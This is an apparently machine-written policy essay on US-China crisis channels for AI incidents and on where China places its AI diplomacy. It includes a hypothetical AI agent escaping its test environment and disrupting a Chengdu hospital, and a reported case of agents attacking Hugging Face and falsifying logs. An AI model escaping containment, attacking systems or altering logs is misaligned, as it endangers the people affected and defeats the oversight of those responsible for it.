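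In 1997 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set up a direct line between them, and it opened the following year. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. In the first hours after the collision, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had trouble getting Chinese officials to answer his calls.

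The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008, but it did not work much better in a crisis. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. That November the two countries agreed to reopen the suspended line, but UA.News reports that they made little use of it.

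Beijing seems to refuse to talk when it wants to show displeasure. Calls may also go unanswered because an officer who picks up the phone before the Party's leaders have settled on a position cannot say much, and may get into trouble for trying.

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on an arrangement closer to an AI warning channel. Each government was to respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and a hotline was to handle requests that stalled. China's side of the ministerial meetings included the police, the intelligence service and the internet regulator, all of which would have a role if an AI agent escaped control in a Chinese network. But those meetings ended after 2017, so the two governments cannot simply add AI to a working arrangement.

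Advance notice of planned events has gone better. On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, and the Pentagon said it had received some warning. China had chosen the date, so it had time to prepare the notice. Officials can't write the notice of an accident ahead of time, but they could agree in advance on a blank form for one.

The American and Chinese armed forces are now working on their own rules for crisis communication. Defence officials from both countries held the first meeting of a working group on the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon said they had discussed further channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but gave no details of any agreement. In September the two governments had promised to speed up work on a memorandum on the subject. Neither government has said how the military channel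 would relate to the AI channel. An incident could easily involve both channels, for instance if an AI system on a drone behaved unexpectedly near a Chinese ship.

### The American risk reduction centre

The State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already does much of what the AI channel would require. Its staff are on duty day and night to exchange messages with more than 55 foreign partners, as arms-control treaties and security agreements require. The center's purpose is to prevent conflicts that start with a misunderstanding, according to Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*.

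That profile describes the department under Biden, when the centre belonged to the arms-control bureau. The same bureau had an office that dealt with the security implications of AI. So Washington, like Beijing, had placed part of its AI diplomacy with arms controllers, who shared a bureau with the staff whose job was to send urgent messages.

China is not known to have an equivalent. The Foreign Ministry's description of the Department of Arms Control's duties does not mention a watch centre. The department may still have a duty officer, as foreign ministries commonly do. That officer could wake a director-general, but would not have standard message forms, a secure link to Washington or regular practice in using them.

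### A hypothetical warning

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the channel would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. He gave the hypothetical example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

It is 2 a.m. on a Tuesday in January in Chengdu, and 1 p.m. on Monday in Washington. An AI agent that an American company is testing has left its test environment and entered a Chengdu hospital's computer network. It locks the staff out of patient records, so doctors postpone operations and divert ambulances. The hospital's engineers trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia and call the police.

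Washington can warn Beijing only once it knows what has happened, and finding out could take longer than all the steps that follow. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July. A similar delay would give Chinese investigators a week to reach their own conclusion. In this example, however, the company notices after only two hours, shuts the agent down and calls the government.

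An American official then has to check that the denial is true. The Treasury or the State Department might not know about a US intelligence agency's secret operation, so someone must ask the agencies whether any of them was in that network. If Washington denied an attack and Beijing later found an American spy tool on the same servers, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the next warning.

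The message needs to give a vice premier a political assurance that the United States did not order the intrusion. It also needs to give the hospital's engineers technical details: the network addresses the agent used, the time it started, what it changed and how to undo the damage.

Meanwhile, the police report is moving up through the Chinese bureaucracy. It accurately describes an attack on a hospital from servers in the United States. Whichever route Washington chooses, its warning should reach China's leaders before they act on the police report.

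A warning could go through the Department of Arms Control, which Sun Xiaobo heads. The American embassy or the risk reduction centre would send the message to the department, most likely to Wang Lei's office for cyber and digital affairs. If it arrived at 4 a.m., a duty officer would have to decide whether to wake Wang Lei or Sun. The message would then go through an assistant or vice minister to Wang Yi, whose Party office can put it before Xi.

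The department would handle the political half of a warning well. Its diplomats have spent years arguing about how states should behave in cyberspace, and they know the difference between a government denying that it ordered something and denying responsibility for it. They could also send an official reply.

They cannot examine the hospital's computers, however, and would have to ask the Cyberspace Administration and the police to do it. Several hours could pass before anybody compared the American addresses with the hospital's records. The department also publicises complaints that the United States uses AI in cyberattacks on China, so its officials might begin by asking whether this was another such attack. Beijing stopped the arms-control consultations in 2024 over US weapons sales to Taiwan, and might ignore a message that came through the same office during a similar dispute.

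**Through the trade team.** Bessent telephones He Lifeng. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on maintaining relations with China, and the two men have met repeatedly. If He Lifeng takes the call, the assurance reaches a vice premier in one step, and the vice premier can quickly call other leaders and ask them to wait for the facts. Their relationship would also help, since He Lifeng has some idea of how Bessent talks when he is worried and when he is bargaining.

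Few people will wake a vice premier over a warning if the aide who received it does not understand it. An interpreter and a trade official may be the only others on the call, and the warning's list of network addresses could sit in an assistant's inbox until morning. The vice premier would still need the police or the Cyberspace Administration to verify the warning.

Trade disputes could also make He suspicious. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip restrictions of November 2026, so the warning would come from a department that helped create China's latest grievance. In this example the call also comes in January, around when the trade truce runs out. He might wonder whether Bessent was admitting to an accident to calm the talks.

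The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could send the addresses straight to China's national computer network emergency response centre, which is under the Cyberspace Administration. Such centres commonly exchange technical warnings with foreign counterparts. Neither government has publicly proposed using this one for the AI channel, but it fits Triolo's view that the work would need dedicated technical staff.

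This is probably the best route for the patients. Engineers could block the addresses within minutes, look for the same agent in other hospitals and help restore the records. They could also test parts of the American account. If they found an address that the warning had listed but the hospital had not yet found, that would show the sender had real knowledge of the incident.

Engineers cannot accept a political assurance on behalf of China, though, so they would have to send it up through the Cyberspace Administration, which has a short route to the top leadership through Cai Qi. But if the intelligence service took over the case, it might tell the centre to stop replying while it investigated. Washington would then get no reply and would not know whether anyone had read the warning.

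### What Beijing could check

Chinese investigators could confirm what the agent did, but could learn much less about why. An intelligence agency could use a commercial AI agent to disrupt a hospital and then call it an accident, and the network traffic might look exactly the same as in a real accident.

Even news that the attack is about to stop could mislead investigators in Beijing. If Washington says that the company will switch the agent off at 4.15 a.m., and the attack stops then, this proves that the Americans have the right agent. It also proves that they could control it, and a suspicious investigator may give that more weight.

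The company's own records would be better evidence, since they should show what people told the agent to do and when it went beyond those instructions. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites, so investigators would want copies that the agent could not have altered. An American company would also probably refuse to send China detailed records of how its model works, given the dispute over copying. On 8 September three American government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, a charge that Beijing rejected.

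Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. In the hospital case, they could agree in advance to share a few facts that reveal little about the model, such as times, addresses and the company's name. Chinese leaders could check these facts while deciding how to respond, and a false statement would be easier to expose later, though the facts would not prove that the attack was an accident.

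None of the three routes works well for both the technical details and the assurance. The safest choice would be to send the details to the emergency centre and the assurance to a senior official at the same time, with the same reference number on both so that officials in Beijing can tell they concern one event. The least demanding useful rule would be to require acknowledgement of receipt within, say, an hour. A Chinese official could do that without accepting the American account, and Washington would at least know that someone had received the warning.

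Washington has also not made clear which agency should receive a warning from Beijing. If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down a hospital in Ohio, an official in Beijing would have to guess whether to call the Treasury, because Bessent negotiated the channel; the State Department, because its risk reduction centre is open all night; or the cyber agency, because its engineers could help.

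## Does the arms-control placement help or hinder talks on AI risk?

The placement probably helps with AI risks that involve weapons and does little for the testing of commercial models. So far it has had no visible effect on who leads the talks with Washington. Few people have written about the department's influence on those talks, but more have asked whether arms control is a good model for AI. Their answers support three different views of the placement.

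The June 2026 Asia Society briefing offers some support for both views. It calls the State Department's arms-control bureau the "natural home" for part of the dialogue, which suggests that having arms controllers on both sides would help. But it also warns that an arms-control framework may prove "unworkable" for commercial models, and argues that China's formal negotiators, whichever ministry they come from, may not control the institutions that matter most.

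Sullivan (2026), Joe Biden's former national security adviser, is closest to the second view. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he argues that AI needs more inventive methods than arms control. No well-known figure argues that the placement hardly matters, but China's Commerce Ministry indirectly supports that view. Global Times reported the ministry as saying that the September 2026 dialogue took place under the trade mechanism.

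### What arms-control diplomats know

Arms controllers are used to writing messages between governments that distrust each other. Before governments exchange notices of missile tests, for example, officials agree on what a notice must contain, how early it must arrive and who receives it. A government does not admit fault by sending one. The AI incident channel has no public rules on any of these points, and Sun Xiaobo's staff could help write them.

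They also know ways to check a promise without seeing everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can visit a plant while its owner covers equipment unrelated to the inspection, a practice called managed access. An AI version might let outside testers query a model on the developer's own computers without getting access to its weights. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

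Asia Society thinks CBRN risks may be the easiest subject on which to begin technical exchanges, because neither country wants third parties to gain such capabilities. Sun's department already represents China on most CBRN weapons, so its diplomats would have less to learn than trade officials would.

An office that handles both weapons and AI can continue work on AI risk between rounds of talks without waiting for another department. Its advantage during the talks themselves is smaller than it looks, because any delegation can borrow an arms-control expert for a day.

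A more serious objection is that the diplomats have yet to make any useful proposals on extreme risks in public, even after the dialogue with Britain, though their experience is a reason to expect some.

### Who would sit across the table

Under Biden, the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability was a fairly close match for Sun's office. Asia Society still named it as a counterpart in June 2026, but DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, had told senators in March that a July 2025 reorganisation merged it with the nonproliferation bureau.

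The merged Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation works on nuclear talks, chemical and biological weapons, and export controls. A different office, the new Bureau of Emerging Threats, leads the department's work on AI threats to national security. It also covers cyberspace, outer space and threats to undersea cables.

Sun's department handles most of these subjects, so he would need counterparts from two American bureaus to discuss them. The lowest-ranking official with authority over both bureaus is DiNanno, an under secretary of state, whose rank is closer to a Chinese vice minister's than to Sun's.

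Both bureaus also have the job of competing with China. According to DiNanno, Emerging Threats promotes American AI security as the "international gold standard" and penalises adversaries who misuse AI. The arms-control bureau helps vet visas to protect sensitive technology, and refusals more than doubled in 2025, mainly for Chinese nationals. Sun's department, in turn, publicises complaints about American cyberattacks, so neither side would begin talks with much goodwill.

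Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, not the State Department, leads the AI talks because Trump had put him in charge of the trade negotiations that produced them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives two more reasons: David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had finished his term in March 2026, and the two trade teams were already discussing AI before the Beijing summit in May. Trump listens to Bessent, but the Treasury has not usually had a major role in AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to be stretched.

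The American government's main experts on testing frontier models work in the Commerce Department, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or stop its release.

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. The White House pushed out one in April, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned within months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June a House committee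 advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to work under the president's science and cyber advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told AP that politics could then alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped that the move would bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen. American testers who work directly with the president's advisers would be more useful in a negotiation, but Chinese officials would have less reason to trust the centre's results if it stopped publishing them.

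Another group of American experts works for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models, under Top Secret conditions, for information that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society considers the Energy Department and this agency the only parts of the US government that have regularly run classified tests of frontier models. No Chinese office is known to run such tests.

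Washington gained another centre of authority over AI in October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on it. The force's leaders come from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). None come from the Treasury or the State Department, so Bessent could agree to something in Shenzhen that a different group has to carry out at home.

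### What happens when counterparts do not match

Suppose Bessent proposes that both countries test frontier models for biological misuse before release, and an arms-control diplomat answers for China. The diplomat can explain Chinese policy on biological weapons but has to send every question about the test to the Cyberspace Administration. The Cyberspace Administration replies in time for the next round, asking how the Americans would grade the results. Bessent has to refer that question to CAISI, so two rounds have passed without progress even though everyone acted in good faith.

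A negotiator who can commit his government will also hesitate to make his best offer to someone who can only report it, because officials in the other capital may treat it as a starting point and ask for more. After a few such meetings, both sides tend to read out prepared positions.

The two delegations may also mean different things by the same words. Asia Society imagines one side that understands AI safety mainly as cyber defence, and a second that wants access to the first side's systems to evaluate them. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model without such access. In Washington, this can sound like a request for American technology. American laboratories also have close ties to their government, which makes them look to Beijing like part of the national-security state.

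The two countries also organise their technical experts differently. CAISI is a single US agency, whereas CnAISDA, its nearest Chinese equivalent, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself. An American who wants to compare test methods would have to choose a member institute and hope that Beijing backed it. Asia Society thinks the dialogue may push China to give a smaller group of testers real authority, and would welcome that.

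It is hard to say how much damage mismatches have done so far. Asia Society says the Geneva channel ended mainly because it was staffed by generalists from the diplomatic service and the White House, where a new president brings in new people. But the Trump administration was lukewarm about the talks and might have dropped the channel even if engineers had staffed it. The best support for the briefing's claim is that the American testing centre survived the change of president, under a new name, while the State Department's technology envoy did not.

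Offices with different names and different places in the hierarchy can work together. For each subject, a delegation needs someone who understands the test, someone who can commit the government, and a reliable way to reach the people who will carry out the promise. An arms-control diplomat could lead such a delegation if the right people came along.

### Habits carried over from weapons talks

Those who expect the placement to hinder talks can point to the slow pace of nuclear diplomacy with China. The sentence on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan, though few reasonable people would oppose it. He describes Chinese officials as inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. They also had to consider Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, because an agreement with Washington would expose a difference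 between China and Russia.

The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao, who advises against rushing into military talks, also cites the difficulty of verification in arms control. A department that has spent years defending nuclear secrecy might be similarly guarded if asked for AI test results.

But the secrecy comes from China's leaders and armed forces. If the ministry moved AI to its science or economic diplomats, they would know no more about the military's systems and have no more right to discuss them. Sun's department wants binding international checks on biological weapons, so its staff do not resist inspection on principle. The worry seems justified for military AI, but much less so for civilian models.

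Critics could also fear that Beijing will stop AI talks over an unrelated dispute, as it suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. The department carried out that decision but probably did not make it alone, because China's top leaders can decide any matter they like. If another office had been in charge of the talks, it would probably have received the same order.

The lack of technical staff is a weakness, but every office likely to lead the talks shares it. Foreign ministries seldom employ people who can test a frontier model, and as far as anyone knows, He Lifeng's trade team has none. Sun's department can bring experts from Tsinghua or the Shanghai laboratory, but it risks becoming one more office that their advice has to pass through.

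The objection that arms control itself does not suit AI is the hardest to answer. Sullivan names five differences from nuclear weapons:

- Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but they cannot count algorithms or easily find out everything one can do.
- The line between peaceful and military uses is fairly clear for nuclear energy, whereas the same AI model can speed up research and help to kill people.
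- Arms control has dealt chiefly with states that threaten each other. AI also brings dangers from terrorists and from systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.
- In the United States, competing private companies develop AI, so more people have to take part in the talks.
- Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will improve, while the effects of a nuclear weapon are well understood.

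Some of these differences are smaller if AI is compared with chemical weapons. Many chemicals have both peaceful and deadly uses, and private companies make them, yet the ban still works through declarations and inspections of civilian plants. Sullivan himself sees some merit in the nuclear comparison and points out that export controls, testing schemes and verification rules took years to devise.

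Arms control works less well for a product that anyone can copy at almost no cost and that its maker may change every week. It offers almost no help with a system that acts against its operators' wishes. Rules on testing and release would also affect large commercial interests, as Asia Society stresses. A company that has to wait a month for approval may lose customers to a rival that does not.

American policy has nonetheless moved somewhat towards arms control. An executive order of June 2026 set up secret tests of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Compliance is voluntary. Asia Society, despite its doubts about arms control, describes the order as a step towards treating some models as strategically significant technology. If Washington continues this way, it will seem less odd for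 Beijing to send an arms-control diplomat to talks on testing.

The answer also depends on what the two governments try to agree on. A treaty limiting the power of AI models would face all the difficulties Sullivan raises, above all verification. Confidence-building measures, such as a warning line or an exchange of testing methods, would face far fewer, because they work even if each side keeps its best models to itself.

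### Chips

The AI talks are more likely to become linked to American controls on advanced chips than to Taiwan, because the controls limit what Chinese developers can build. Fudan University called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Outsiders can count chip deliveries much more easily than they can judge whether a government takes AI safety seriously.

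Washington has tried to keep chip controls separate from AI risk. During the May summit in Beijing, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not a major topic. Trump first said they had not come up, then said they had. Washington appears to have kept them off the agenda in September, and China's Commerce Ministry did not list chips among the subjects of that round.

Even the approved chip sales show how little trust there is. In May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, under licence. Each could buy up to 75,000. Under rules from January, the US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials worried that somebody could tamper with them there. Nvidia had not delivered any by late May, when Fudan University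 published its analysis.

Beijing had a good opportunity to link AI talks to other disputes in November, when Washington tightened its restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit. China still promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, Rediff reported. There is no public sign that Beijing withdrew from the dialogue in response.

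China could put far more pressure on the United States by withholding minerals that American industry needs than by cancelling a meeting on AI safety. Its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire at the end of November. Xi also wanted to preserve his relationship with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told NDTV that Chinese officials blamed the latest restrictions on divisions within the American administration.

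One calm month is too little evidence that the subjects will stay separate. Keeping chips off the agenda avoids an argument that nobody at the talks can settle, but it also leaves Beijing with less to gain from them. Bessent has said the United States can discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the talks are meant to reduce dangers while American chip controls keep China behind.

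The choice of negotiator could affect how easily the two sides compromise on chip controls. Sun's department would probably present the controls as a violation of the right to peaceful technology, as it does at the United Nations, and it is hard to bargain over a matter of principle. He Lifeng can treat chips as one item in a larger bargain, which makes a compromise easier but also lets him withhold cooperation on AI safety until he gets something in return.

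### If leaders and the trade team decide anyway

Either the presidents or Bessent and He reached most of the two governments' agreements on AI, with no known role for Sun's department. Asia Society argues that it matters most which officials can explain the dangers of frontier AI to Xi in terms that influence him. Some of these officials may never meet an American negotiator. On this view, moving responsibility for AI between Foreign Ministry departments would change very little.

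The American side is similar. In September, Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times. Reorganizing the State Department's bureaus could not overcome that reluctance.

However, leaders usually leave definitions to officials, who spent more than a year on the Lima sentence before Biden and Xi could affirm it. The unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military decisions did not get such work. An arms-control diplomat would have asked early on what counts as a "major" military action. The placement therefore seems to matter least when leaders decide whether to talk, and more when someone has to put their decision in writing.

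### Four items on a possible agenda

How much the department can contribute depends on the subject. Beijing has not published a division of work for the AI talks, so the table's entries are inferences from each body's known powers.

| Agenda item | Who can discuss it | Who can commit China | Who would carry it out | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Department of Arms Control | Xi Jinping, who also chairs the Central Military Commission | People's Liberation Army | Hardly at all, beyond comparing published policies |
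| Biological misuse | Department of Arms Control, with the science ministry | Top leaders, once the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies agree | Cyberspace Administration, testing laboratories, developers | Test models whose weights are public |
| Cyber incidents | The department's cyber and digital office, or the trade team | He Lifeng for a simple duty to reply; top leaders for anything broader | National emergency response centre, police, companies | Send test messages; compare warnings with victims' records |
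| Loss of control | Cyberspace Administration and its standards committee; Sun for general principles | Top leaders, once the regulators agree | Developers, under the Cyberspace Administration | Repeat tests on released models; unreleased ones stay hidden |

Nuclear command is the subject that best suits the department, but it is the hardest to verify because no foreign inspector will see the software in a Chinese warning centre. The two governments could still agree on definitions, such as whether a program that ranks possible responses to an attack counts as part of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The department's natural American counterpart is the merged arms-control bureau, joined by the Pentagon.

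Talks on biological misuse have better prospects. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American testers can download a model and see whether it gives dangerous help, without asking Beijing. CAISI already assesses Chinese models, though Asia Society warns that these assessments are sometimes political, which makes CAISI an awkward diplomatic partner. Chinese testers have less access because the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private.

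The State Department has its own reason to discuss biology. DiNanno told the Senate that his staff were trying to make Trump's proposed AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention a reality "in the very near term". He also said that arms-control agreements must be verifiable and enforceable. China wants a binding verification protocol as well. This subject would suit a meeting between DiNanno's arms-control bureau and Sun's department better than almost any other. However, the system would look for illegal weapons programmes, which is a different task from stopping a chatbot from helping a terrorist.

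Responding to cyber incidents requires speed more than treaty expertise. The two governments could test the channel by sending a practice message at an agreed hour and timing the reply. But Asia Society expects cyber talks to be especially sensitive because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models. Discussing weaknesses that AI can exploit could help the other side's hackers.

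The arms-control placement helps least in talks on loss of control. The people who understand that risk work in laboratories and on standards committees, and the most worrying model may be one that a company has not released. Outside testers can repeat published experiments on available models, such as those on whether a system behaves differently when it detects a test, but they have to rely on what a country tells them for everything else.

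### What experts have discussed without officials

Chinese and American experts have been working on several of these items for years. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019. According to Xiao and colleagues, it had met 14 times by June 2026, and each side had published three reports on AI terms. The dialogue began long before the Geneva meeting and continued while official talks were stopped.

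More than 30 people took part in the thirteenth round, in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. CISS's director, Da Wei, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, gave remarks. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that the round focused on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. Such a framework ranks risks by severity so that governments can save their strictest measures for the worst. The experts used specific scenarios to discuss which measures each kind of risk would require.

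They also worked on what each side means by "loss of control". This matters in practice because Chinese documents use the phrase for several different problems. A negotiator who knows this can ask which problem a Chinese counterpart has in mind before promising to prevent it.

The Dubai round included two exercises, one on threats to national security from non-state actors and one on AI systems that behave inconsistently. The participants also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, starting from what Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. Tsinghua CISS does not say what the tiers were, how the exercises ended or where the experts disagreed, so its account is better evidence of the agenda than of the results.

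Bessent later mentioned some of these subjects, such as non-state actors and runaway agents, when he described the official talks. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, wrote an essay calling for better communication about major AI incidents. The two governments announced their channel four months after the visit. Officials may have taken ideas from the experts, but they may also have been reacting to the same news, since AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer.

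Xiao writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading, and that a growing number think some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Experts who volunteer to meet their counterparts probably worry more about AI than their governments do. They can still draft a text that officials later adopt, much as the scientists behind the Tianjin guidelines did for biological research, but they cannot order laboratories to follow it.

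The series may also need more people who build and test models. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommended bringing more scientists and technical experts into Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks. They work at Sandia National Laboratories and suggested that American national laboratories, including Sandia, help run the talks, so they had some stake in the proposal. It still makes sense, because Sandia belongs to the nuclear agency that has tested models for weapons knowledge.

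A Track 1.5 meeting could bring those testers together with people from the Shanghai laboratory and diplomats from Sun's department, without requiring anyone to speak for a government. US officials would first have to engage seriously with China's AI safety experts. In June 2026 Asia Society wrote that they, including those from CAISI, had not done so, even at international meetings that both attended.
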